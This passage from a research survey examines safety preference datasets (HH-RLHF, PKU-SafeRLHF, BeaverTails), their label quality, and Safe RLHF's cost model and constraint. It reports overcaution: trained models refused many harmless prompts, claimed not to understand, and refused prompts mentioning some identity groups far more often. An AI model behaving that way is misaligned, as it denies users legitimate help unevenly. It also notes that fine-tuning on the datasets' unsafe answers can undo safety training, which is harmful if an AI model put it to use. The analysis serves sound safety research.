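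| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Identity terms removed | 21.4% | 59.3% |

All three models learned to tell the two kinds of prompt apart to some degree, even though few of the chosen responses they trained on were proper refusals. On a separate test that invites toxic text, a classifier also gave all three lower toxicity scores after training on the full data than after training on the helpfulness part alone. For GPT-2 on toxic prompts, the average worst score in 25 attempts fell from 0.52 to 0.19. Judging which of two bad replies is better therefore provides some information about safety.

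The models trained on the full data also refused between a sixth and a third of the harmless prompts. In many of these refusals, the model said it didn't understand. For example, when asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full data apologised, said it didn't understand and asked the user to rephrase, while Pythia trained on the helpfulness part alone answered the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full data and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part.

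One would expect this if models had copied the 44.5% of chosen responses that were failures. That explanation remains a guess, because the researchers never trained a model on the acceptable responses alone. Their method of detecting refusals also complicates the table. They used string matching, searching each output for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and cut outputs off at 50 tokens. A model that fails to understand a question about bombs counts as having refused it, so part of the 61.2% may be confusion too.

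The models also refused prompts about some groups more often than others. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of these harmless prompts when they mentioned African Americans and 88% when they mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". In the training data, "young" and "old" appear more often in the helpfulness part, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the red-teaming part. The models seem to have learned to associate some groups with harmful prompts.

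Removing the pairs with identity terms lowered refusals for almost every group, which supports that explanation. But the models didn't improve overall, because all three became less likely to refuse unsafe prompts and Pythia refused slightly more of the safe ones. Chehbouni and colleagues did not intend this version as an improved dataset.

More broadly, they object to how other researchers explain over-refusal. They surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite HH-RLHF's original paper, and half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable consequence of safety. The two do conflict when a user asks for full instructions for a poisoning, but not when a model claims not to understand a question about contracts. The experiment supports them on that point, at least for models of this size. It is unclear whether current models, which are vastly more capable, would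 learn the same confusion from the same pairs.

### The PiKacHHU cleaning

Kumar and colleagues used the data to test whether DPO makes a model safer if training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. They had GPT-4o-mini select pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The filter kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs, or 11.8% (the match with the audit's 11.8% is a coincidence). The researchers released these pairs as PiKacHHU.

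The first four rows below are their figures. The last three follow by subtraction, assuming the safety check was the only reason for dropping a pair.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pairs | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Safe chosen, unsafe rejected (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
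| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe chosen, safe rejected | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, 17.8% of chosen responses were safe. Filtering kept the 16.0% of pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, so both responses were safe in 1.8% of pairs. Since 2.1% of rejected responses were safe, the remaining 0.3% of pairs had a safe rejected response and an unsafe chosen one.

These last rows don't fit Kumar and colleagues' description of PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels as "effectively inverted". Their example is a question about hiding a license plate to steal gas, where the chosen reply offers advice and the rejected one doesn't. By their own numbers, fewer than 200 of the 43,452 pairs are like that. Nearly all the other pairs they discarded had two unsafe responses, in an order that may well have been right. Swapping the labels would fix almost nothing, because these pairs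 have no safe response.

Most of the discarded HH-RLHF pairs had two safe responses, and there was usually nothing wrong with them. Kumar and colleagues explain that "rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful, not less safe, but this is true only of the helpfulness part and not of the red-teaming part. Their example is a request for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, where the chosen reply is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one politely declines. Chehbouni and colleagues list the same request among the red-teaming prompts. If the pair came from the red-teaming part, a worker who was supposed to pick the more harmful reply picked the refusal by mistake.

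### Why 43.7% and 6.6% can both be right

The audit team reported that 43.7% of HH-RLHF's chosen responses are harmful, while the cleaning team reported that 6.6% are. Most of the difference probably comes from which responses each team looked at.

The audit covered only the harmlessness part. Kumar and colleagues used single-turn conversations and don't say which part they came from, but their 49,388 pairs are more than the harmlessness files contain (44,849, counting test data). Their sample must include helpfulness pairs, and probably a great many. If about a quarter of the harmlessness pairs come from a first turn, the sample has around 11,000 of them, and more than three quarters of it is questions about recipes, history and holidays. Few replies to such questions are dangerous, whether chosen or rejected.

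The 6.6% amounts to about 3,260 unsafe chosen responses. If they all came from those 11,000 red-teaming pairs, the rate there would be about 29%, which is much closer to the audit's figure. The audit also included later turns, not just first turns, and replies in red-teaming conversations tend to get worse as the conversation goes on.

Different criteria and judges account for some of the remaining difference. The audit could count a friendly answer to a silly attack as harmful, while GPT-4o-mini applied a policy with four named areas. GPT-4o-mini is also somewhat lenient. Kumar and colleagues found that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it labeled a response safe that people considered unsafe. No one has published labels from both methods on the same responses, so how much each factor contributes is unknown. The audit's figure is the relevant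 one for someone about to train on the harmlessness files.

### PKU-SafeRLHF against its own labels

The 82.2% for PKU-SafeRLHF is harder to explain. The dataset orders its responses in more than one way, so we first need to establish what "chosen" meant. Kumar and colleagues describe it as the safer of the two responses but don't name a column. In the data that Ji and colleagues use to train their cost model, the "winner" of a pair is the *more* harmful response, so anyone who treated the winner as the chosen response would get mostly unsafe ones.

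The subtraction above rules this out. Among pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, annotators chose the safe one about 98% of the time (16.0 against 0.3). An ordering by harm would give the reverse, and an ordering by helpfulness would surely give a more mixed result. An ordering by harmlessness fits best, but a single preference that weighs helpfulness and harmlessness together is also possible.

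The dataset's own safety labels appear to show far fewer unsafe responses than one would expect if the column was right. Ji and colleagues tested several moderation filters against their labels, including one from OpenAI that caught 5% of the unsafe responses and flagged almost none of the safe ones. Because this filter let nearly everything through, it could be correct 53% of the time, as it was, only if about half the responses were safe. In the cleaning sample, GPT-4o-mini judged about 90% of the responses unsafe, counting chosen and rejected together. If half of all responses are safe and annotators consistently choose the safer one, at least half of the chosen responses must be safe, compared with 17.8% in the cleaning.

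This comparison is rough because the test set for the filters may have been balanced on purpose. But other users of the dataset also found more safe material. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) took 9,733 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, from the "benign set" of an 83,400-pair version and treated them as absolutely safe. The cleaning implies that only 1.8% of pairs have two safe responses.

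One possible reason is a stricter standard. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators could label a reply to a harmful question safe if the reply didn't enable the harm. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared these labels with verdicts under a stricter policy and found systematic differences, mainly over replies that state relevant facts in a neutral tone. For example, two judges might disagree about whether a reply that describes how burglars usually enter houses is safe.

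That effect seems too small to explain the difference between half and nine tenths, especially since GPT-4o-mini erred towards leniency when checked against human labels. The responses in that check came from trained models answering benchmark prompts, so it didn't test the judge on the datasets. The policy's four areas are also narrower than PKU-SafeRLHF's 19 harm categories, which include copyright and environmental damage, so fewer responses should count as harmful under the policy.

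The selection of pairs is the more likely explanation. On Hugging Face, Ji and colleagues list 164,000 rows in the main PKU-SafeRLHF file and 81,100 in the single-preference file. Kumar and colleagues started from 43,452 and don't explain how they got that number. If an earlier step favoured harmful exchanges, 82.2% could be accurate for their sample but badly wrong for the full dataset. An easy way to settle this would be to run the same judge over the full file and compare its verdicts with the existing labels. Until someone does, it is safer to quote the figure as applying only to those 43,452 pairs.

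### What the cleaning gained

Models trained on PiKacHHU became much safer. Kumar and colleagues started with "abliterated" versions of three chat models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, modified to remove their built-in refusals. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, these versions gave harmful responses 85% of the time on average. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned pairs reduced this rate to 23.5%.

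None of this shows that cleaning helped, because the main experiments include no model trained on the uncleaned pairs. Every method in them, including the baseline, uses PiKacHHU, so they fairly test the order of training but not the filter. Testing the filter would require training the same models on all 92,840 raw pairs, and also on a random 10,931 of them to account for the difference in size.

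The closest thing to a comparison is a side experiment with BeaverTails. For each prompt, Kumar and colleagues made up to 50 pairs of one response that the dataset's annotators had voted safe and one they had voted unsafe, for a total of 45,175 pairs. They don't mention checking these pairs with GPT-4o-mini. After ordinary DPO on this larger set, LLaMA-3-8B gave harmful responses 72% of the time, compared with 22% after PiKacHHU. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 59% and 38%.

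This may mean that the AI judge's filter produces cleaner pairs than the annotators' votes. But the BeaverTails set also had different prompts, with about ten pairs per prompt, and each model was trained only once. GPT-4o-mini both selected the PiKacHHU pairs and graded the benchmark responses, so a model trained on its safety judgments had an advantage in the test.

The gap in over-refusal may also be due to the models and their training rather than the cleaning. After ordinary DPO on PiKacHHU, the three models refused 0.1%, 0% and 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, while the small models in the HH-RLHF audit refused 16% to 34%. The small models had barely learned to hold a conversation, while the larger ones were finished chat models whose training adjusted only a small set of added weights.

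Cherednichenko and Klypa got a less favorable result with base models from eight families, which they trained briefly to follow instructions and then aligned on PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO and SafeDPO both made the models much harder to attack, but also made them refuse more benign requests and give worse answers. SafeDPO swaps or discards every pair whose chosen response is labeled unsafe, so its over-refusal can't have come from training the models to prefer those responses.

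## What do separate safety labels add?

No pair in HH-RLHF has both a helpfulness and a harmlessness judgment, so a reward model trained on the whole collection must infer from the conversation which standard the worker applied. Bai and colleagues tested this by training reward models on eleven mixtures of the two halves, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each. Models trained on only one half failed badly on the other, so the two standards conflict.

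Some later datasets handle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by having annotators rank every pair of responses separately for each quality and label each response safe or unsafe. Developers can then train a separate model for each quality and decide later how to combine the two.

### The conflict inside one reward model

Larger reward models are better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness loss ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that a reward model trained on both kinds of data may first classify the request as reasonable or harmful and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models would do this better.

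Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the conflict in small models. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, starting from several sizes of GPT-2 and SmolLM2. A third learned from the helpfulness half, a third from the harmlessness half, and a third from both. The table shows their average accuracy on three sets of pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies. Guessing would score 50%.

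| Trained on | XSTest, refusal is right | XSTest, answering is right | Dangerous requests, refusal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 0.2% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 95.8% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 41.6% |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed reward models often do worse than specialised ones. Across their eight safety tests, the harmlessness-only models average about 71% and the mixed models about 61%. But the harmlessness-only models score higher by preferring a refusal almost every time. If the two XSTest columns count equally, the harmlessness-only models average 52%, the helpfulness-only models 51%, and the mixed models 75%. Only the mixed models learned to tell the two kinds of request apart, but they also became less safe, preferring the dangerous answer in more than half of the pairs in the last column.

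To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers picked out the neurons that were most active on each kind of data. About half of these were the same in the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on the safety tests and 4.4 points on the helpfulness tests. Copying in the shared neurons' activity from the helpfulness-only model and from the harmlessness-only model tended to move the safety results in opposite directions, but this pattern hardly appeared on the helpfulness tests. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that the conflict would be milder in large ones.

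### BeaverTails: a label first, then two orderings

BeaverTails, from Peking University, was the first dataset with separate orderings (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Its annotation has two stages. In the first, an annotator reads a question and one answer and checks them against 14 harm categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. The answer is labeled safe if the exchange poses no risk in any category, and unsafe otherwise.

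The annotator judges the question and answer together. A frightening question with a responsible answer counts as safe because the answer removes the risk. Many content filters instead score each message separately, so they may block a question that could have been answered safely.

In the second stage, annotators see several answers to one question, with the safety labels attached, and rank them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking ignores harm, so a full and accurate recipe for an illegal drug ranks high for helpfulness but very low for harmlessness.

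The second stage depends on the first, because a rule places every safe answer above every unsafe one in the harmlessness ranking. The ranking therefore adds information only when both answers have the same safety label. Under this rule, a wrong label in the first stage also produces a wrong order in the second, unless the annotator notices. Annotators could flag labels they thought were wrong, and the researchers then corrected the affected comparisons.

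The full release has 333,963 entries, each a question-and-answer pair with one person's safety label, but only 99,734 of the pairs are distinct. On average, a little over three people labelled each pair, so most answers have several independent safety judgments, which few preference datasets offer. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe".

### PKU-SafeRLHF: severity and a third ordering

Many of the same researchers later made PKU-SafeRLHF, which has more harm categories, a severity level for every unsafe answer, and a single-preference ordering alongside the dual preferences.

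| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 16,851, drawn from earlier red-teaming collections | 44,600, of which two language models wrote 77.6% |
| Source of the answers | Alpaca-7B | Three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | None | Minor, moderate, severe |
| Safety labels | 333,963 | 265,000 |
| Preference records | 361,903 | 166,800 |
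| Orderings | Dual | Dual and single |
| Annotators | More than 70 people | 28 people, with suggestions from GPT-4 |

(Alpaca is a family of simple chatbots that researchers made by training Meta's Llama models on 52,000 example instructions. They have had little safety training, so they produce plenty of both safe and unsafe answers.)

Ji and colleagues print a record in which a user asks how to break into a government database and both answers describe sending deceptive emails to staff. The annotators marked both answers unsafe, put them under national security and cybercrime, and rated them severe. They judged the first answer more helpful and the second less harmful. If they had given only a single preference, they would have had to choose one answer overall, and the record wouldn't show that both were dangerous.

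The two orderings sometimes agree. In another record, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer explains how to hide the payment, and the other points out that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The second answer ranked higher in both orderings.

The helpfulness guidelines also cover pairs of refusals. For a question about hurting people with sulfuric acid, annotators should prefer a refusal that explains the danger and gives first-aid advice over a bare "Sorry, I can't help you". Both answers are safe, so the difference between them shows up in the helpfulness ordering and not in the safety labels.

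Over-refusal is harder to learn about from these data. The question-writing models were instructed to write harmful questions that "we would not want language models to respond to". A dataset made mostly of such questions has few harmless requests that look dangerous, so annotators have few chances to mark a refusal as unnecessary.

The three severity levels measure how far a harm spreads and who would have to deal with it. Minor harm breaks no law, and a person can handle it alone. Moderate harm requires the government or professionals to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. A single killing is rated moderate because it affects one person, so a "moderate" label can cover very serious harm.

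The levels also reflect a legal and political standard. The guidelines list an organised but unauthorised medium-sized protest as moderate harm to public order, and voicing views about overthrowing the government, without any action, as moderate harm to national security. Many people in other countries would not consider either one harmful. A developer who trains on the labels unchanged adopts that standard.

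### How much of it is machine-made?

Language models contributed to every part of PKU-SafeRLHF, which is known as a human preference dataset. Alpaca3-70B wrote 63.6% of the questions, and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, which was built without the usual refusals, wrote 14.0%. The researchers chose 30 example questions for each harm category, across the three severity levels. They gave the question-writing models these examples, the severity rules and a list of safety guidelines, and asked for three questions of rising severity that broke some of the guidelines.

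Alpaca3-70B then added a backstory to make the questions longer and more varied. For example, a bare question about dumping industrial wastewater becomes one from a factory owner who is tired of paying for treatment. The questions are more varied than those in BeaverTails and average 28.1 tokens, compared with 18.5, but they are two language models' imitations of what a malicious user would ask.

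Software also selected the answers before anyone compared them. For each question, an Alpaca model wrote one answer and then ten more. The software kept the three that differed most from the first, removed any garbled text, and picked one of the remaining answers at random to complete the pair. This avoids near-identical pairs, which are tedious to judge. It probably also makes the comparisons easier than those between two ordinary samples from the same model.

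Ji and colleagues introduced GPT-4 into the annotation because people had given inconsistent labels even after long training. Annotators read GPT-4's suggested labels and written analysis for each answer before deciding. GPT-4 then checked 20% of each finished batch, and batches with a pass rate below 80% went back for relabelling. After that, a human team checked another 10%, and the researchers checked a further 5% to 10%. Because GPT-4 influenced both the labelling and the checking, the labels in this dataset aren't quite independent human judgments.

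### How a safety label fixes zero

The main training method for these data is Safe RLHF. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train two models on the same pairs. The first is an ordinary reward model $R$, fitted to the helpfulness ordering alone with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second is a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Let $y_h$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_\ell$ the less harmful one. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a response with an unsafe label and $-1$ for one with a safe label. The cost model's loss for one pair is

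$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(x, y_h) - C(x, y_\ell)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_h\, C(x, y_h)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_\ell\, C(x, y_\ell)\big).$$

The first term depends on the ranking of the two responses and has the same form as the reward loss. The other two depend on the safety labels and are low when unsafe responses have costs well above zero and safe responses have costs well below zero.

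In the bleach example, the warning is labelled safe and the plain "yes" is labelled unsafe. If the cost model gives the warning a cost of −1 and the "yes" a cost of 1, the difference is 2 and the ordering term is 0.13. Each label term is 0.31, so the total loss is 0.75. Adding 10 to both costs makes them 9 and 11. The difference is still 2, so the ordering term doesn't change, which is why pairs alone can't set a zero point. But the warning is labelled safe and now has a cost of 9, so its label term rises to 9.0. The total loss rises to 9.1, and training brings the costs back down.

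The labels also help when both responses are dangerous, because they record that even the better one is dangerous. If the pair is "yes" and "yes, but open a window", the ordering term gives the plain "yes" a higher cost, and the label terms push both costs above zero.

Dai and colleagues explain the label terms with an imaginary response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a response $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is

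$$P(y \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(x, y) - C(x, y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(x, y)\big),$$

where $\succ$ here means "more harmful than". An unsafe label records that $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$, and a safe label records the opposite. Each safety label is therefore one more comparison, against a response that nobody has to write. Since $y_0$ has a cost of zero for every prompt, the labels also put costs for different prompts on a common scale, which pairs alone can't do.

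The formula for this loss in the PKU-SafeRLHF paper has only the two label terms and omits the ordering term, which the surrounding text describes. Without the ordering term, the cost model is just a classifier, so anyone who wants to use this loss should copy the formula from Dai and colleagues.

On held-out data from the first round of training, the cost model put 95.6% of responses on the correct side of zero and ordered 74.5% of pairs correctly. In the second and third rounds, it put about 85% of responses on the correct side. Ji and colleagues later had people grade the safety of answers on a scale where 3 or lower meant unsafe. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, so it matched people's boundary between safe and unsafe answers, at least on average.

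### Training under a constraint

With both models in place, the aim is to be as helpful as possible without being harmful. Ideally, no response should ever have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't guarantee that for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues use an average instead:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x, y)\big] + d \le 0.$$

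The averages cover the chatbot's own responses to the training prompts, and $\theta$ stands for the chatbot's parameters. The number $d$ is a safety margin that the developer chooses. (In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) and some other papers, the threshold appears on the right-hand side, so a larger value there makes the rule looser.)

A model can satisfy a constraint on average cost and still give dangerous responses. Suppose nine responses have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 10. The average is −0.8, which satisfies the constraint when $d$ is zero, even though one response in ten is very harmful. Setting the margin $d$ to 1 brings the total to 0.2, and the model fails the constraint. The margin makes it harder, but not impossible, for low-cost responses to offset harmful ones.

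To solve the problem, Dai and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty with a weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big].$$

Training alternates between improving the chatbot and adjusting $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that also take images, gives the adjustment as

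$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $k$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. Say $\lambda$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the chatbot breaks the constraint with $J_C = 2$, then $\lambda$ rises to 1.22 and harm counts for more in the next update. If the chatbot is safely inside it with $J_C = -2$, then $\lambda$ falls to 0.82 and helpfulness counts for more. The updates also divide by $1 + \lambda$, so at $\lambda = 4$ the cost has four fifths of the total weight and the reward has one fifth.

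The zero point matters at this step. If a developer instead trained on $R - \nu C$ with a fixed weight $\nu$, adding 10 to every cost would lower every combined score by the same amount and leave the best chatbot unchanged, so the zero point would not matter. Under the constraint, the same change would make a safe chatbot look dangerous, and $\lambda$ would increase.

Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. The moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did, according to GPT-4's judgments. In an idealised version of the problem, a fixed weight equal to the value where $\lambda$ settles would produce the same best chatbot. If so, the main benefits of the zero point are that nobody has to search for that weight and that training can put less weight on reducing harm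 once the chatbot is safe enough.

Later researchers have mostly kept the two models and changed the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one method that replaces the average cost with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both target the problem of the one very harmful response in ten. The paper's own method balances reward against cost as the chatbot writes, without changing the chatbot's weights.

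### Did the labels cause the improvement?

Safe RLHF made the Alpaca model safer. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B for three rounds, with new preference data in each round and new red-teaming questions from the second round on. Annotators judged 53.1% of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. Human evaluators also rated the final model much higher on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. The gains imply that people would pick it over the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

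That result doesn't show what the labels contributed, because the data, the method and the prompts all changed too. Ji and colleagues ran more revealing comparisons for BeaverTails. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model to the original Alpaca-7B, so 50% would mean no improvement. PPO is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

| Training method | Judgments it used | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins |
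|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Two orderings and safety labels | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Constrained, with the highest of 14 harm probabilities as the cost | Helpfulness ordering and category labels | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Constrained, with the average of 14 harm probabilities as the cost | Helpfulness ordering and category labels | 69.4% | 59.1% |
| PPO | One ordering that mixes both qualities | 65.1% | 68.6% |
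| PPO | HH-RLHF | 64.9% | 66.2% |

The first three rows use the same constrained algorithm but differ in the cost. In the second and third rows, 14 classifiers trained on the category labels replace the cost model, so the harmlessness ordering is not used. Wins for harmlessness fall from 82.6% to 64.5% or lower, which is worse than plain PPO with a single preference. On this evidence, labels are a poor substitute for an ordering. Once a classifier confidently rates both a slightly dangerous answer and a very dangerous one as unsafe, its training does little to make it separate them, so the chatbot gets little credit for becoming less dangerous.

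The classifiers may also have been at a disadvantage because a probability never goes below zero. A chatbot could not bring its cost below a constraint set at zero, so $\lambda$ would keep rising. But Dai and colleagues also tried a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, which can be negative, and it too improved harmlessness much less than the full cost model.

None of the rows isolates the effect of the safety labels by keeping both orderings and removing only the labels. The fixed-weight experiment comes closest because it does not use zero as a threshold, but its cost model was still trained on the labels.

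The table also doesn't show that two orderings are better than one, because Safe RLHF and the single-preference run differ in both the annotation and the algorithm. Dai and colleagues made a similar comparison, in which annotators gave a single overall preference for the responses from the first round. Conventional RLHF on these preferences notably improved helpfulness, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. They also report that annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, a benefit that doesn't depend on the algorithm.

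PKU-SafeRLHF has the same problem. Ji and colleagues used ordinary RLHF with the single preferences and Safe RLHF with the dual preferences, and compared each trained model with its own starting point.

| Starting model | Quality | BeaverTails, dual | PKU-SafeRLHF, single | PKU-SafeRLHF, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | Helpfulness | 76.8% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca1 | Harmlessness | 83.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
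| Alpaca2 | Helpfulness | 78.7% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Alpaca2 | Harmlessness | 63.8% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | Helpfulness | 74.9% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Alpaca3 | Harmlessness | 77.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Moving from single to dual preferences raised Alpaca2's harmlessness win rate from 88.6% to 94.0%, and Alpaca3's by a similar amount, but Alpaca1's barely changed. The table doesn't separate the effects of dual preferences, safety labels and the constrained algorithm. The win rates are also measured against the starting models, and Ji and colleagues report no direct comparison between the single-preference and dual-preference models.

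Ji and colleagues don't name the judge for the wins in this table, although GPT-4 judged the corresponding comparisons for BeaverTails and Safe RLHF. If GPT-4 also judged these, it was grading models trained on labels it had helped write.

The choice of dataset mattered more than the number of orderings. In all six rows, models trained on single preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF beat models trained on dual preferences from BeaverTails, even though the BeaverTails models were trained with the more elaborate algorithm. When Ji and colleagues directly compared models trained on each dataset's dual preferences, the PKU-SafeRLHF models won 81% to 92% of the time.

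Part of the reason may be which models wrote the answers. All of the BeaverTails answers came from Alpaca1. When the researchers trained Alpaca1 with dual preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF's lead on harmlessness was only 2.8 points. The lead was 30.2 points for Alpaca2 and 15.4 points for Alpaca3. PKU-SafeRLHF includes answers from both of those models, but BeaverTails doesn't. A cost model trained on one chatbot's answers may score another chatbot's answers less reliably. However, the pattern doesn't hold for helpfulness, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

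### Overlapping categories and moderation

Harm categories overlap, so one answer can fall into several. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the correlation between "economic crime" and "white-collar crime" is 0.55. If each category covered a tenth of all answers, an answer in one would also be in the other about 60% of the time, compared with 10% if the two were unrelated. Insulting behaviour also overlaps with discriminatory behaviour, and privacy violations overlap with cybercrime. In BeaverTails, the correlation between discrimination and hate speech is about 0.41. Ji and colleagues describe a trade-off in which finer categories give more detail about an answer but are harder to keep separate.

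Because the categories overlap, the number a response falls into is a bad measure of harm. An embezzlement scheme may fall into three categories while instructions for a killing fall into one or two. This may be why, in the BeaverTails experiment, the highest of the 14 probabilities worked better as a cost than their average. A missing category is also weak evidence that a harm is absent, because PKU-SafeRLHF's guidelines let annotators leave out a category if its harm is much smaller than the harm in the others.

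Safety labels can also be used, without preference data, to train moderation models, which check a chatbot's answers or its users' questions before anyone sees them. Ji and colleagues trained one on PKU-SafeRLHF that correctly classified 93% of answers as safe or unsafe, compared with 88% for Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 78% for the first Llama Guard. The comparison favours the new model because the test used labels from the dataset it was trained on, while Meta built its models around other categories.

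The same filter was much less reliable at judging severity. It identified 85% of the moderate answers, but only 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones. The overall accuracy of 85% does not show these differences. A company that wanted to block severe harm but only warn users about minor harm would need a more accurate filter.

Moderation has become one of the main uses of these datasets. *RSafe* (2025) and *AprielGuard* (2025), both about safety filters, list BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF among their data. The datasets' answers come from weak chatbots, but this matters less for moderation because a filter has to recognise bad answers as well as good ones.

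### The risk of publishing harmful answers

A dataset with safety labels has to contain unsafe answers, and the labels make them easy to find. BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Safe RLHF all acknowledge that someone could use their data to train a harmful assistant, and they condemn doing so. The BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF licences forbid commercial use, but this would do little to stop someone who intends harm.

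*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) fine-tuned models on the unsafe answers from both datasets while developing a defence against this kind of attack. The answers come from small chatbots, and most of them probably contain little that a determined person couldn't find elsewhere. The greater danger is that training on them can undo a more capable model's safety training. HH-RLHF carries some of this risk too, but it has no safety labels, so an attacker would first have to sort the answers.

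### Later datasets with the same design

*Safe RLHF-V* extends the design to images. It describes a dataset, BeaverTails-V, that pairs each question with a picture, records separate preferences for helpfulness and safety, and uses the minor, moderate and severe levels from PKU-SafeRLHF. The harm categories now have two tiers, with nine broad domains divided into 20 narrower categories. This eases the trade-off between detail and overlap, because users can rely on the broad domain when the narrow categories are hard to tell apart.

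Detailed labels still don't suit every purpose. *SGM* (2025), which builds a test for toxic output, found that BeaverTails-V's annotations didn't fully fit its needs. It selected the most harmful examples from each domain and kept only the pictures.

NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 is a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. According to *AprielGuard*, its safety labels come from human annotators and a jury of several language models that assess whether each response is safe. PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, relied on GPT-4 alone for its machine judgments, so one model's quirks could affect the whole dataset. Using several models reduces that risk if they make different mistakes.

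Other researchers are moving away from fixed categories. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that takes a safety policy as part of its input. The model's developers reused BeaverTails by rewriting its 14 categories by hand as policies in their own template. They also use a set of 120,000 multi-turn conversations whose safety labels depend on custom policies written by users. The same answer can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another, so a label from this set can only be interpreted together with its policy.

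## How are ratings and safety labels turned into chosen and rejected pairs?

A safety label or a helpfulness score describes one response, but reward models and DPO need pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Teams therefore have to choose a rule for turning labels and scores into pairs. Two teams that start from the same correct labels can train quite different models because they used different rules.

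### Four responses, six possible pairs

Suppose a user names a stranger and asks for her home address. A model writes four responses, and annotators give each one a safety label and a helpfulness score from 1 to 4.

| Response | Content | Safety label | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A flat refusal | Safe | 1 |
| B | A refusal that explains the privacy problem and offers a lawful route, such as a process server who can deliver legal papers | Safe | 3 |
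| C | The address | Unsafe | 4 |
| D | Partial help: the street, without the house number | Unsafe | 2 |

Four responses make six pairs. Here "B > A" means that B is chosen and A is rejected.

| Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | C > B, C > D, C > A, B > D, B > A, D > A |
| Best against worst, by helpfulness | C > A |
| Safe over unsafe | A > C, A > D, B > C, B > D |
| Safety first, then helpfulness | B > A, B > C, B > D, A > C, A > D, C > D |

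Under the helpfulness rule, the response that gives out the address is the chosen one in all three of its pairs. Pairing the best response with the worst is popular because it gives one clear pair per prompt, but here that pair rewards the model for giving out the address instead of refusing.

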